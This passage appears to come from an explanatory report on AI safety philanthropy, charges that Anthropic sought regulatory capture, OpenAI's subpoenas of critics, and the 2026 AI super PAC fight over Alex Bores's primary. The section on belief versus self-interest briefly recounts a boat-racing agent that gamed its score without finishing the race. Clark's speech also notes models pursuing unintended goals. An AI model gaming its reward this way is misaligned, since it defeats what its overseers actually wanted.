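The two Bull Moose documents also differ on partisanship. The report's summary says that 99.8% of the $611 million went to Democrats, while the press release applies the same percentage to donations by Anthropic's founders, board and employees. If the summary is right, Republicans got little more than $1 million. Yet the summary includes Bankman-Fried among the donors, and FTX's managers sued to recover about $31 million, or about 5% of the total, from Republican and conservative groups. The report may have counted only contributions that donors had to disclose,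 which would leave out much of FTX's money for conservatives. The finding about Moskovitz himself is better supported.

### Money from Anthropic

The Bull Moose Project reaches $43 billion by adding $37.8 billion in pledges from Anthropic's seven co-founders, who have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (March 2026) also gives the $37.8 billion figure. Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, assumed that each founder owned about 1.8% of a company worth $380 billion, making 80% of each stake about $5.4 billion. In November, Anthropic went public at a value of roughly $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). If each founder still owned the same percentage, their pledges would be worth over $170 billion. But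 the pledges do not specify causes, and Transformer expected some of the money to go to global health.

New donors could make the field less dependent on Moskovitz. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* projects that Longview's giving will grow almost sixfold in 2026 and that the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, will start with $250 million. Coefficient Giving's share would fall from over 70% to about 56%, even as its spending more than doubles. But much of the new money would come from fortunes made in AI, so groups would depend less on one donor and more on an industry they are trying to restrain.

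The field's funders already had ties to AI companies. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI came with a board seat for Holden Karnofsky. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic and that industry-backed super PACs accuse "doomers" of seeking rules that would favor the company. In 2025 Moskovitz moved a $500 million Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle, according to Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*. The move weakens the charge that he stands to profit personally, but it does not remove the problem The Next Web raised, that the budget for independent scrutiny of AI now rises and falls with the value of AI companies.

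Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and led the latest revision of its safety policy, which recommends outside reviews of safety claims. Transformer quotes him acknowledging that the company's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. Those nonprofits differ in which donations they accept. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, takes no money from AI companies or their executives and says it has turned down other gifts to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in the field, accepts money from large AI labs. The Center for AI Safety and MIRI had no published policy on donations from the labs' employees.

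Some of the harshest criticism comes from people who want stricter limits on AI. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, accused Coefficient Giving of denying her group money because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. Coefficient Giving may also have thought her group ineffective, as it did the Center for AI Policy. In November 2026, *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argued that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and that others should take the lead. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said his organization was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and described Anthropic's donors as a collection of individuals whose plans he could not predict (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

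Those individuals may still rely on the same advisers. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism’s New Kingmakers* predicts that many of them will turn to Coefficient Giving and Longview, which would give the field more donors but few new people to choose the grants. They are also unlikely to make the field look less Democratic, so a conservative group that needs a recognizably conservative donor would have to look elsewhere. By March 2026, Anthropic employees had given $401,250 to support four candidates identified by Transformer, all Democrats.

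## Accusations that Anthropic and its allies sought regulatory capture

Opponents of AI regulation accuse Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture by exaggerating the dangers of AI to win rules that would burden its competitors. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, made the best-known version of this accusation in October 2025. Some critics of effective altruism have nearly the opposite worry, that Anthropic's money will soften the movement's demands on AI companies. Regulatory capture is an old idea, and the economists who developed it also suggested ways to check whether a particular rule is an example of it.

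### Stigler's trucks and Yandle's bootleggers

George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit, rather than governments imposing it mainly to protect the public. An industry might want subsidies, fixed prices or restrictions on substitutes, and Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to try to keep out new rivals. For instance, the federal board that regulated airlines had not let in a new trunk carrier since 1938. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although readers now identify it with the idea.

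Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from railroads. In Texas and Louisiana, a truck that served only one railroad station, and so did not compete with the railroad, could carry 14,000 pounds. A truck that served two or more stations could carry only 7,000, although the same load wears out the road equally. Across the country, limits on four-wheel trucks were lower where railroads made shorter hauls, the trips on which trucks competed best. Limits were higher where more farmers had trucks and where the roads were better. Both the railroads' interests and concern for the roads seem to have shaped the rules.

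An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes a milder version of the theory by the economist Sam Peltzman, in which rules can do the public good and still favor big companies. For example, proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and an established drugmaker can afford this more easily than a small one.

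Bruce Yandle explained how such rules attract support in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, had reviewed proposed regulations for the government in the 1970s and was surprised to find that companies sometimes feared losing costly rules. His model was the laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support them on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they shut down the legal competition. The two groups need not conspire, and the Baptists can be sincere. Yandle later called the theory "crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, but by then economists and lawyers had applied it to subjects as different as antitrust and the North American Free Trade Agreement.

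### Andreessen's version

In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the theory to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World*. His Baptists were people who believe that AI threatens humanity, and his bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of approved AI companies, protected from competition by startups and open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. He thought the bootleggers usually win, and cited the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis. The biggest banks kept growing after it passed. Peltzman uses the same example and agrees that the law's costs pushed out many smaller banks, but a rule can have that side effect whether or not big banks helped to write it.

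Andreessen also stretched the theory by writing that anyone who receives a salary or grant "to foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger, and that safety researchers are "paid to be doomers." By that standard, a grant from Open Philanthropy is enough to discredit the person who takes it. But Yandle's bootleggers profited from the law itself, whereas a researcher's grant seldom depends on whether a bill passes. The writer Alan Jacobs, annotating Andreessen's essay, followed one of the links that supposedly showed people being paid to attack AI. It led to a project by researchers already at Stanford, who had found many benefits as well as causes for concern.

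On a podcast sponsored by his firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), Marc Andreessen said that big companies wanted "a government-protected cartel." Confino (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’* that the firm would not say which companies he meant. He had some grounds for suspicion, because Sam Altman and other executives had recently told Washington they would welcome regulation. Deborah Raji, who does not oppose regulation, later raised the same worry about licensing. But Andreessen had interests of his own, since his firm invests in startups and he sat on the board of Meta, which was giving its models away. a16z's *The Precautionary Empire* later cited his argument to explain why the firm had built a political program.

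### Clark's essay and Sacks's charge

In October 2025, Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic and led its policy work, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley. He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes. People who look closely at AI, he said, instead find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine." He noted that Anthropic's latest model sometimes acted as though it knew it was a tool, and that AI systems were starting to write parts of the code for their successors. He called himself an optimist about the technology, but also "deeply afraid."

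Clark called for little regulation in the speech, and he did not propose a license or a pause. He wanted AI companies to listen more to labor groups, religious leaders and the general public. He urged people to force the companies to share data on jobs and mental health, and to publish details about systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. A suspicious reader could still have seized on his remark that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things."

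Sacks responded on X on October 14 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem," as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. The post did not mention effective altruism. Lee (2025), in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, attributed it to frustration that had been building for months. Anthropic had opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws that year and had hired former Biden officials. Both would probably have annoyed the White House even if Anthropic had never employed an effective altruist.

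Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He added on X that working with startups had changed Anthropic's views on regulation and shown it the importance of a federal standard, according to Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI*.

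A week after Sacks's post, Dario Amodei (2025) gave a longer reply in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He listed Anthropic's work for the government, including a two-year, $200 million agreement with the Defense Department, and its praise for Trump's AI Action Plan. He also quoted Vice President JD Vance approvingly. He wrote that Anthropic had objected to only one provision of Trump's big budget bill, the ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. The vote also weakens Sacks's claim that one company was mainly responsible for state regulation. Many other organizations opposed the ban, and Gizmodo found little evidence that Anthropic was driving the states.

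Reid Hoffman also defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). As a major Democratic donor, he was unlikely to persuade a Republican White House.

Anthropic still had access to officials that winter. On December 2, its head of national security, Tarun Chhabra (2025), submitted *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* as testimony to a Senate subcommittee. Two days later, Amodei met administration officials and senators from both parties to try to repair relations, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025).

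### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 Sacks claimed that EA billionaires had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. He complained of a "Doomer Industrial Complex," shortening the name "AI Existential Risk Industrial Complex" that he had used earlier that year. He cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt's estimate of the billionaires' spending and the poll in which Americans were less positive about AI than Chinese respondents.

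The poll cannot support that conclusion because China and the United States differ in many ways besides their exposure to EA donors, including government control of the press. A better test, which Sacks did not offer, would compare American opinion before and after the spending, or compare people who had seen the groups' material with people who had not.

An Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Roytburg that the organization believed technology had drastically improved people's lives, and that leaders "across the political spectrum" shared its view that AI also posed unprecedented risks. Weiss-Blatt described the field as a top-down movement with no grassroots. Matthew Adelstein, the student who writes about effective altruism, thought it "more fragmented and less sinister" than that. He added that a risk is no less serious because some wealthy people worry about it.

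Weiss-Blatt and Adelstein could both be partly right, since a few donors can fund hundreds of groups without directing their work. But concentrated funding is regulatory capture only if the donors stand to profit from the rules. The best evidence that donors stood to profit is the Anthropic stake Dustin Moskovitz held before moving it into a nonprofit vehicle.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

While OpenAI was fighting Elon Musk's lawsuit over its restructuring, its leaders seemed to believe that Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg were behind some of its critics, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits*. In Yandle's terms, OpenAI suspected that bootleggers were paying the Baptists who called for its regulation. The company subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits*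 (2025).

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode, gave the best-known account. Encode had criticized OpenAI's restructuring and worked on SB 53, a California bill requiring large AI companies to disclose more about safety. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI subpoenaed both Encode and Calvin in early August. A sheriff's deputy served Calvin at home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Calvin wrote in a post, reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, that OpenAI had demanded all his private communications about SB 53. To avoid distracting from the bill, he kept quiet until October, after the governor had signed it, and then accused OpenAI of intimidation.

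Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the subpoenas routine fact-finding. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to stop the restructuring, and OpenAI wanted to know whether its competitors had ties to the groups opposing it. Kwon also said that sheriffs commonly deliver subpoenas and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only submitted comments about harmonizing it with other standards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

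Kwon's explanation justifies asking who funded Encode, but the demands went much further. The Midas Project, a small watchdog group, had to produce its communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other advocates. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said that if OpenAI had just asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish." OpenAI may have hoped that the messages would reveal coordination with Musk or Meta. But in late August, a magistrate judge ruled that OpenAI would have to wait to seek more evidence about Musk's $97.4 billion bid for the company and any part Meta had played in it (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*).

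Johnston, of The Midas Project, avoided handing over everything OpenAI wanted, at least for a time. But when he later tried to buy legal insurance, every insurer refused, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. The group became uninsurable because of a suspected tie to Musk, rather than a documented one to effective altruism.

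### Who bears the cost of SB 53 and the RAISE Act

If Anthropic wanted to hold back startups, SB 53 was a poor way to do it, because the law puts its heavier duties on the largest AI developers. They must publish their safety protocols, while companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt from that requirement. Amodei says Anthropic proposed an early version of the exemption. Smaller companies that train very large models have some lighter duties, such as reporting serious safety incidents, but few startups can afford to train models of that size.

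The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train the most advanced models. It could have applied to a well-funded startup that had not yet sold anything. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law that December after legislators agreed to replace the spending threshold with a $500 million revenue threshold like California's.

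A successful startup might not stay exempt for long. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months of 2025. At that pace, a company with $100 million in revenue would reach the $500 million threshold in less than eight months. But by then it could easily afford to write and publish a safety protocol.

The exemption does not fully clear Anthropic, because Stigler expected small companies to win concessions even from rules that served an industry's interests. When the government limited oil imports in 1959, it gave the smallest refiners a quota equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day and the largest only 3.8%. The quotas still protected domestic oil producers from foreign competition. But SB 53 doesn't restrict who can sell AI, so it is hard to see what the big companies get in return for sparing the small ones.

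Anthropic's likeliest advantage from SB 53 is over its large rivals. It had published a safety policy since 2023, so the law required less new work from it than from a company with weaker practices. Those rivals did not seem alarmed by the law. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, said the company was "pleased" with it, and that Meta called it a step in the right direction. Companies have reasons to be polite about a law that has already passed, so this is only modest evidence that it was harmless to them. Anthropic had also declined to endorse a stricter California bill the year before. That makes little sense if it wanted to burden its rivals with paperwork, but it would suit a company that wanted rules it could easily follow itself.

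Limits on chip exports fit the theory of capture better. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* called for strict export controls and transparency standards. Export controls make it harder for Anthropic's Chinese competitors to get the best chips, while American chipmakers lose sales. Stigler treated tariffs as a way of controlling entry, and cutting off a foreign rival's supplies can have a similar effect. Yet Anthropic has also restricted its own sales to Chinese-controlled companies, a decision that Amodei says cost it significant short-term revenue. And Republican senators such as Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley want to keep advanced chips from China for reasons unrelated to Anthropic's profits. Sacks, in any case, had accused the company of harming American startups through state laws.

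### What Anthropic gained and lost

Anthropic's revenue rose sevenfold during these disputes, but before SB 53 took effect in 2026, so regulation does not explain the growth. A reputation for caution may have helped the company attract customers and researchers, but it could have had that advantage without any new law.

Anthropic's political stance turned the president's AI adviser against it, and its limits on military use of its models later led to a break with the Pentagon. If it cared only about money, it would have had to think a modest disclosure law was worth a feud with the White House. But it may not have foreseen how angry the administration would become, so these conflicts do not prove that it was acting on principle.

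Anthropic's lobbying budget was unremarkable for the industry. It spent $910,000 in the second quarter of 2025, nearly triple the previous quarter's amount, and hired an outside lobbying firm, according to Gizmodo. OpenAI had spent more in 2024 than Anthropic had so far in 2025. Silicon Valley firms had meanwhile put more than $100 million into super PACs to promote AI before the 2026 elections, though that sum was for a long election campaign rather than three months of lobbying. Anthropic later paid for election spending too.

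Sacks had business interests in the debate too. In July 2025 his venture capital firm, Craft Ventures, backed Vultron, a startup that makes AI tools for federal contractors. The press release advertised that a White House AI adviser had co-founded Craft. Sacks and Craft said they had sold large parts of their AI investments. Capture theory applies to people like Sacks as much as to Anthropic, since investors can profit from blocking a rule and large companies from getting one passed.

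### How to tell belief from self-interest

Anthropic's leaders could sincerely fear AI and still profit from regulating it. Clark and Amodei were writing about the dangers in December 2016, when both worked at OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Clark recalls that they described an AI agent trained to score points in a boat-racing game. The agent never finished the race because it had found that it could score more by circling back to the same barrel, crashing into walls and setting itself on fire each time. This was about four years before Anthropic existed, so they could not have invented the worry to help the company. But a supporter's motives, sincere or selfish, don't determine whether a particular bill is good.

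The drafts of SB 53 and the letters about it would show whether Anthropic proposed the exemption for startups and whether it asked for anything that would hurt its rivals. The accusation would look stronger if Anthropic later asked lawmakers to lower the $500 million threshold or to require a license for new models, and weaker if it supported outside audits that could delay its own releases.

Stigler's work on trucking suggests another test. After federal licensing began in the 1930s, the number of licensed carriers fell steadily while the freight they hauled grew immensely. If the number of companies developing advanced AI also fell despite growing demand, Andreessen would have some of the evidence he lacked in 2023. He would still have to show that regulation, rather than the price of chips, had driven companies out.

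## Campaigns against the sponsors of state AI bills

The sponsors of the best-known state AI bills, Alex Bores of New York and Scott Wiener of California, both ran for Congress in 2026. Leading the Future, the AI industry's main super PAC, spent about $8 million against Bores and tied him to "doomers," effective altruists and Sam Bankman-Fried. He lost his primary by four points. It is hard to tell how much the effective altruism charge contributed to his loss. The group also attacked him over immigration enforcement, and committees that favor AI regulation spent more than twice as much to help him.

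### SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and let the state's attorney general sue those that did not. Opponents could easily tie the bill to EA because one of its co-sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had taken money from both Bankman-Fried and Open Philanthropy. Anthropic tentatively supported an amended version without endorsing it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill over worries that it was too broad and would stifle innovation, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026).

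Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which relied mainly on disclosure, and Newsom signed it that fall. Matsui (2025), a California Democrat in the House, soon cited the law as "a common-sense framework" in a letter opposing federal plans to block state AI laws.

Bores worked at the data company Palantir and several startups before winning a seat in the New York State Assembly in 2022. He revised his AI bill, the RAISE Act, with industry contacts and dropped a requirement for outside audits, according to INR Forum's *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026), a copy of a Politico Magazine article. One friend warned him, "Brother, these are not your friends." The legislature passed the bill by wide margins in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version in December. The industry's allies described the final law as significantly scaled back.

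Bores is a "doomer" only in the loose political sense. His bill defined catastrophic harm as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which is far short of extinction. In Newsio's *Here's what's in the RAISE Act* (2025), he said that the abilities that might let AI cure diseases might also let it "build a bio weapon," and that he wanted companies to manage that risk.

### Leading the Future's founders and funds

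Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, the investor Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity. Fortune (2025) reported that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had supported the ten-year ban on state AI laws that the Senate rejected.

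Two political consultants ran Leading the Future: Zac Moffatt, a Republican, and Josh Vlasto, a former chief of staff to New York governor Andrew Cuomo. Vlasto also spoke for Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024, a success Leading the Future hoped to repeat. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the group's stated goals included countering "doomer" voices. Its leaders warned of "a vast force out there that's looking to slow down AI deployment," but said they supported "sensible guardrails."

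The group claimed to have raised more than $125 million in 2025, but its federal filings and those of its two affiliates showed a little over $50 million, according to Sludge's *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* (2026). The affiliates were Think Big, for Democratic races, and American Mission, for Republican ones.

On November 17, 2025, Moffatt and Vlasto named Bores, who was running for the Manhattan seat that Representative Jerry Nadler was giving up, as their first target. Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025) reported that they accused him of "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country in AI. They mainly argued, as industry groups do against most state AI laws, that a patchwork of rules would slow American companies and help China. Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward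 an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* reported that Vlasto also portrayed Bores that month as a tool of effective altruism.

### The advertisements against Bores

Think Big's first ad appeared in December, when Hochul was still deciding what to do with the RAISE Act. It mostly attacked the bill, which Think Big claimed would create "a chaotic patchwork of state rules" and cost New York jobs. Think Big also claimed that Bores was "backed by groups funded by convicted felon Sam Bankman-Fried," as quoted in Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election*, and asked if that was "really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids." The ad showed a picture of Bankman-Fried in prison ("I think I put him in an orange jumpsuit," Vlasto told Politico) after a news story about a fundraiser for Hochul that Bores had co-hosted and that "proponents of effective altruism"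 had attended.

In January, Think Big switched to an ad about Bores's old job, accusing him of making hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE, enabling ICE, and powering their deportations." ICE is the federal agency that carries out deportations, and its raids were dominating the news. Think Big spent $326,000 on this ad, compared with nearly $120,000 on the first, according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026).

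Bores's years at Palantir overlapped with its ICE contract, but he said he had never worked on that contract and had quit because of it. His campaign sent Think Big a letter demanding that it withdraw the ad as "false and defamatory." Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's founding backers, had himself co-founded Palantir. Vlasto said Lonsdale had given only to the Republican affiliate. In the same statement, he accused Bores of trying to please "his ideologically motivated doomer supporters," though the ad was about ICE.

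A Think Big mailer brought up Bankman-Fried again in March 2026, telling voters that Bores had once received more than $100,000 in support from him and that "Bankman-Fried's buddies are bankrolling Bores for Congress." Izaguirre (2026) reported in *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway's ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist* that by June, a Think Big ad was calling Bores "bought and sold." Vlasto had already told Nguyen, a reporter at The Verge, that the supposed buyers were Anthropic and the "Effective Altruist community."

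The EA charge was therefore a regular part of the campaign but rarely appeared on its own. Think Big showed voters a famous criminal and mentioned the movement only in passing. Vlasto used the word "doomer" with reporters, although Bores's campaign joked that the group was also mailing such language to people "who have never heard the word." In its statement, reprinted in the appeal *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, the campaign called the effort one of the most inept in recent memory. Bores had predicted that his opponents would avoid AI because most voters agreed with him about it, and their second ad did avoid it, though the first did not.

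### Checking the Bankman-Fried claim

CoinDesk checked state election filings and found the mailer's figure of more than $100,000 correct, according to *Sam Bankman Fried's past political cash gives AI PAC fuel*, MEXC's copy of the article. The support dated from 2022, when Bores first ran for the Assembly. The Intercept's *FTX-Backed PACs Expand the Crypto Lobby in Congress* (2022) reported that Bankman-Fried's brother Gabe had co-hosted a fundraiser for Bores. Bores won the primary by fewer than 500 votes, so the help may have mattered.

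Bores was also one of only two state-level candidates in New York to get support from a PAC affiliated with Bankman-Fried. The other was Lieutenant Governor Antonio Delgado. Protect Our Future spent more than $100,000 on him, according to City & State's *A cryptocurrency billionaire is spending big in New York congressional primaries* (2022). But this was before FTX collapsed, when a third of Congress was taking money from its executives.

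The claim about Bankman-Fried's "buddies" is much weaker. In the last quarter of 2025, Bores raised about $420,000 from people affiliated with AI safety groups and another $364,000 from employees of the major AI labs. Many of the safety groups grew out of effective altruism, and a commenter on the forum post *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* praised the "EA-minded staff around him." These EA ties are real, but they don't make the donors friends of Bankman-Fried, who was in prison. Bores's campaign did not respond to CoinDesk. He did defend his donors who work at the labs, telling Politico that "a lot of people in the industry want reasonable regulations."

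Some of Alex Bores's supporters treated their association with him as a risk. One relabeled a post asking for donations to make clear that it did not represent the whole EA community. A second appeal, *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, told readers to consider the "potential career capital costs" before giving. In the comments, one reader proposed that Coefficient Giving's political arm spend $1 million on the race, then had second thoughts because its involvement might turn left-wing critics of AI against Bores.

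### Anthropic's $20 million

Two former congressmen, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First in November 2025 to oppose Leading the Future. Carson thought the fight over cryptocurrency had lacked such a "countervailing voice." In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to the related nonprofit Public First Action. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that Anthropic described the nonprofit as a group that "opposes federal efforts to freeze state progress."

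Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), so it does not have to name its donors. Voters knew about Anthropic's gift to it only because the company announced it. The group has ties to three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans and the bipartisan Public First PAC. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that a few employees of Anthropic and Adobe had given Defending Our Values PAC between $1,000 and $100,000 each. Campaign Finance Dashboard shows that a committee, apparently Jobs and Democracy PAC, received $2.65 million from Public First Action and spent about $6 million on Bores.

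A week after that announcement, the network's Democratic arm put $450,000 into the race, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Its first ad said "right-wing billionaires" were trying to buy the seat. Bores was then campaigning against the influence of AI money with millions of dollars in support from an AI company's allies.

The gift made the opponents' accusation easier to document. In December, Think Big had to go back to 2022 to find a link to EA money, but by May Vlasto could point to a rich company with EA ties. He was already making the charge in November, before the gift. The money also could not have bought the passage of the RAISE Act, which came eight months before the gift.

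Adam Kovacevich, who leads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that the industry might never have formed its super PAC if Anthropic had not promoted state AI laws. This suggests that the industry objected mainly to the legislation. Public First Action's choice of allies is also evidence against seeing it as an EA project. By April, Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent about $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who dismissed existential risks as science fiction in 2023.

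### Why Bores lost

Micah Lasher won the primary on June 23 with 39.1% of the vote to Bores's 35.0%, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. Committees with ties to Anthropic spent $19.26 million for Bores, and Leading the Future's network spent $8.15 million against him. The *Update* put the spending against him at about $2.5 million in April, and Think Big (2026) reported a running total of $6.46 million to election regulators on June 10. More than two-thirds of that spending therefore came after the ads and mailers about Bankman-Fried and ICE had first appeared. There is no public breakdown of how much went to each message.

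Bores was an underdog before the campaign against him began. Lasher, a former Nadler aide, had Nadler's support, and a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on him, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. The field also included Jack Schlossberg, President Kennedy's grandson, and George Conway, a prominent critic of Trump. Candidates had to defend their positions on Trump, immigration and Israel in the congressional district with the country's largest Jewish population, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler*.

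Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) argued that Lasher's victory was not a simple success for industry money. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and promised to pursue much the same agenda as Bores. On election night he told both AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." The Verge had asked before the vote whether AI money was a political liability even when it came from the "good guys." Lasher's remark suggests that he thought it was, and it would have been harder for Bores to say the same.

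The EA attack by itself probably moved few votes. Rethink Priorities had found that very few American adults knew what effective altruism was, although awareness would surely be higher in a wealthy, well-educated Manhattan district. AI was not a leading concern either, ranking 29th in importance out of 39 issues in a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people. To hurt Bores, Think Big showed Manhattan Democrats a convicted fraudster or connected Bores to deportations. "We're going to run the campaign that's most effective," Vlasto said of the ICE ad.

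The attacks may even have helped Bores by making him famous. The *Update* gave him a 20% chance of winning in October 2025 and 30% in April, and credited part of the rise to favorable coverage of his fight with the industry. Prediction markets put him at 41% shortly before the vote. The change in his odds doesn't isolate the effect of the attacks, because groups also spent money supporting Bores, and the *Update*'s writer was raising money for him. But the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that the "doomer" label sank his candidacy.

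Other politicians may have been a more important audience than voters. Adam Billen of the advocacy group Encode thought Leading the Future's real purpose was "to scare other legislators into submission." Monique Priestley, a Vermont state representative who works on technology, said of the industry's pressure, "It's terrifying." The *Update* relays second-hand reports from friends in Washington that advisers were telling members of Congress to avoid pro-safety positions. The reports describe fear of the super PAC's money, which legislators with no EA donors would have the same reason to feel.

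### Wiener's race in San Francisco

Wiener ran for the seat that former House speaker Nancy Pelosi was giving up. The industry had at least as much reason to oppose him as it had to oppose Bores, since he had written two major AI bills and the first had an EA-funded sponsor. Leading the Future had also named California as one of the first states where it would work. Yet an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office in the summer of 2026 named Bores as the only candidate the group had opposed. Kovacevich called Bores's primary the only race so far in which the two AI camps had fought.

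EA ties alone were apparently not enough to bring on a multimillion-dollar attack, since Wiener did not face one even though the *Update* ranked his campaign as the next-best donation after Bores's. The super PAC may have targeted Bores because he was less established and was running in front of the New York press. Someone familiar with the industry's political spending described the logic to Politico: "Defeat one of eight candidates and call it a victory."

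Wiener was more vulnerable on the left, where Saikat Chakrabarti, a former chief of staff to Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, was running against him. Progressives' complaint about AI safety groups is nearly the opposite of Vlasto's. Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Senator Bernie Sanders, told Politico that the groups were "comfortable with the politics around this centrism, of coziness around AI development." He also accused them of spending heavily against people who wanted to pause AI. The passage, which a commenter quoted under the *Update*, criticizes the coalition without mentioning Wiener, but the criticism was easy to extend to him because Anthropic had endorsed SB 53. Shakir liked Bores, whose fight with the industry's super PAC made it hard to portray him as friendly to the industry.

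### The 2026 primary record

Leading the Future did well in the early primaries. In March, two Republicans it had backed, Chris Gober with $750,000 and Jessica Steinmann with $500,000, won nominations in Texas, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). Gober had little record on AI, and the group's ad for him did not mention AI. By summer, 25 of the 28 candidates it had backed had won their primaries, two were in undecided primaries, and one, the former congressman Jesse Jackson Jr., had lost.

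Public First Action had backed candidates in 11 races by then, and only Bores had lost, according to the same article, though Axios had described the group's first-night results as mixed. Both groups mostly supported incumbents, who usually win, so their records look better than they are. Bores's primary was one of the few competitive races. Leading the Future beat Bores, its chief target, but did not keep a supporter of AI regulation out of the seat.

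Both networks had plenty of money left for the fall. Leading the Future held $31.5 million at the end of June after moving $20 million to its affiliates, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Carson planned to spend in 50 to 60 races by November.

Axios judged in July that AI alone was not yet deciding races, and Kovacevich had thought it too early to call either side's strategy a complete success or failure. Public First Action's other candidates won their primaries despite money from a company with EA ties, but Leading the Future had not taken the opposite side in any of those races.

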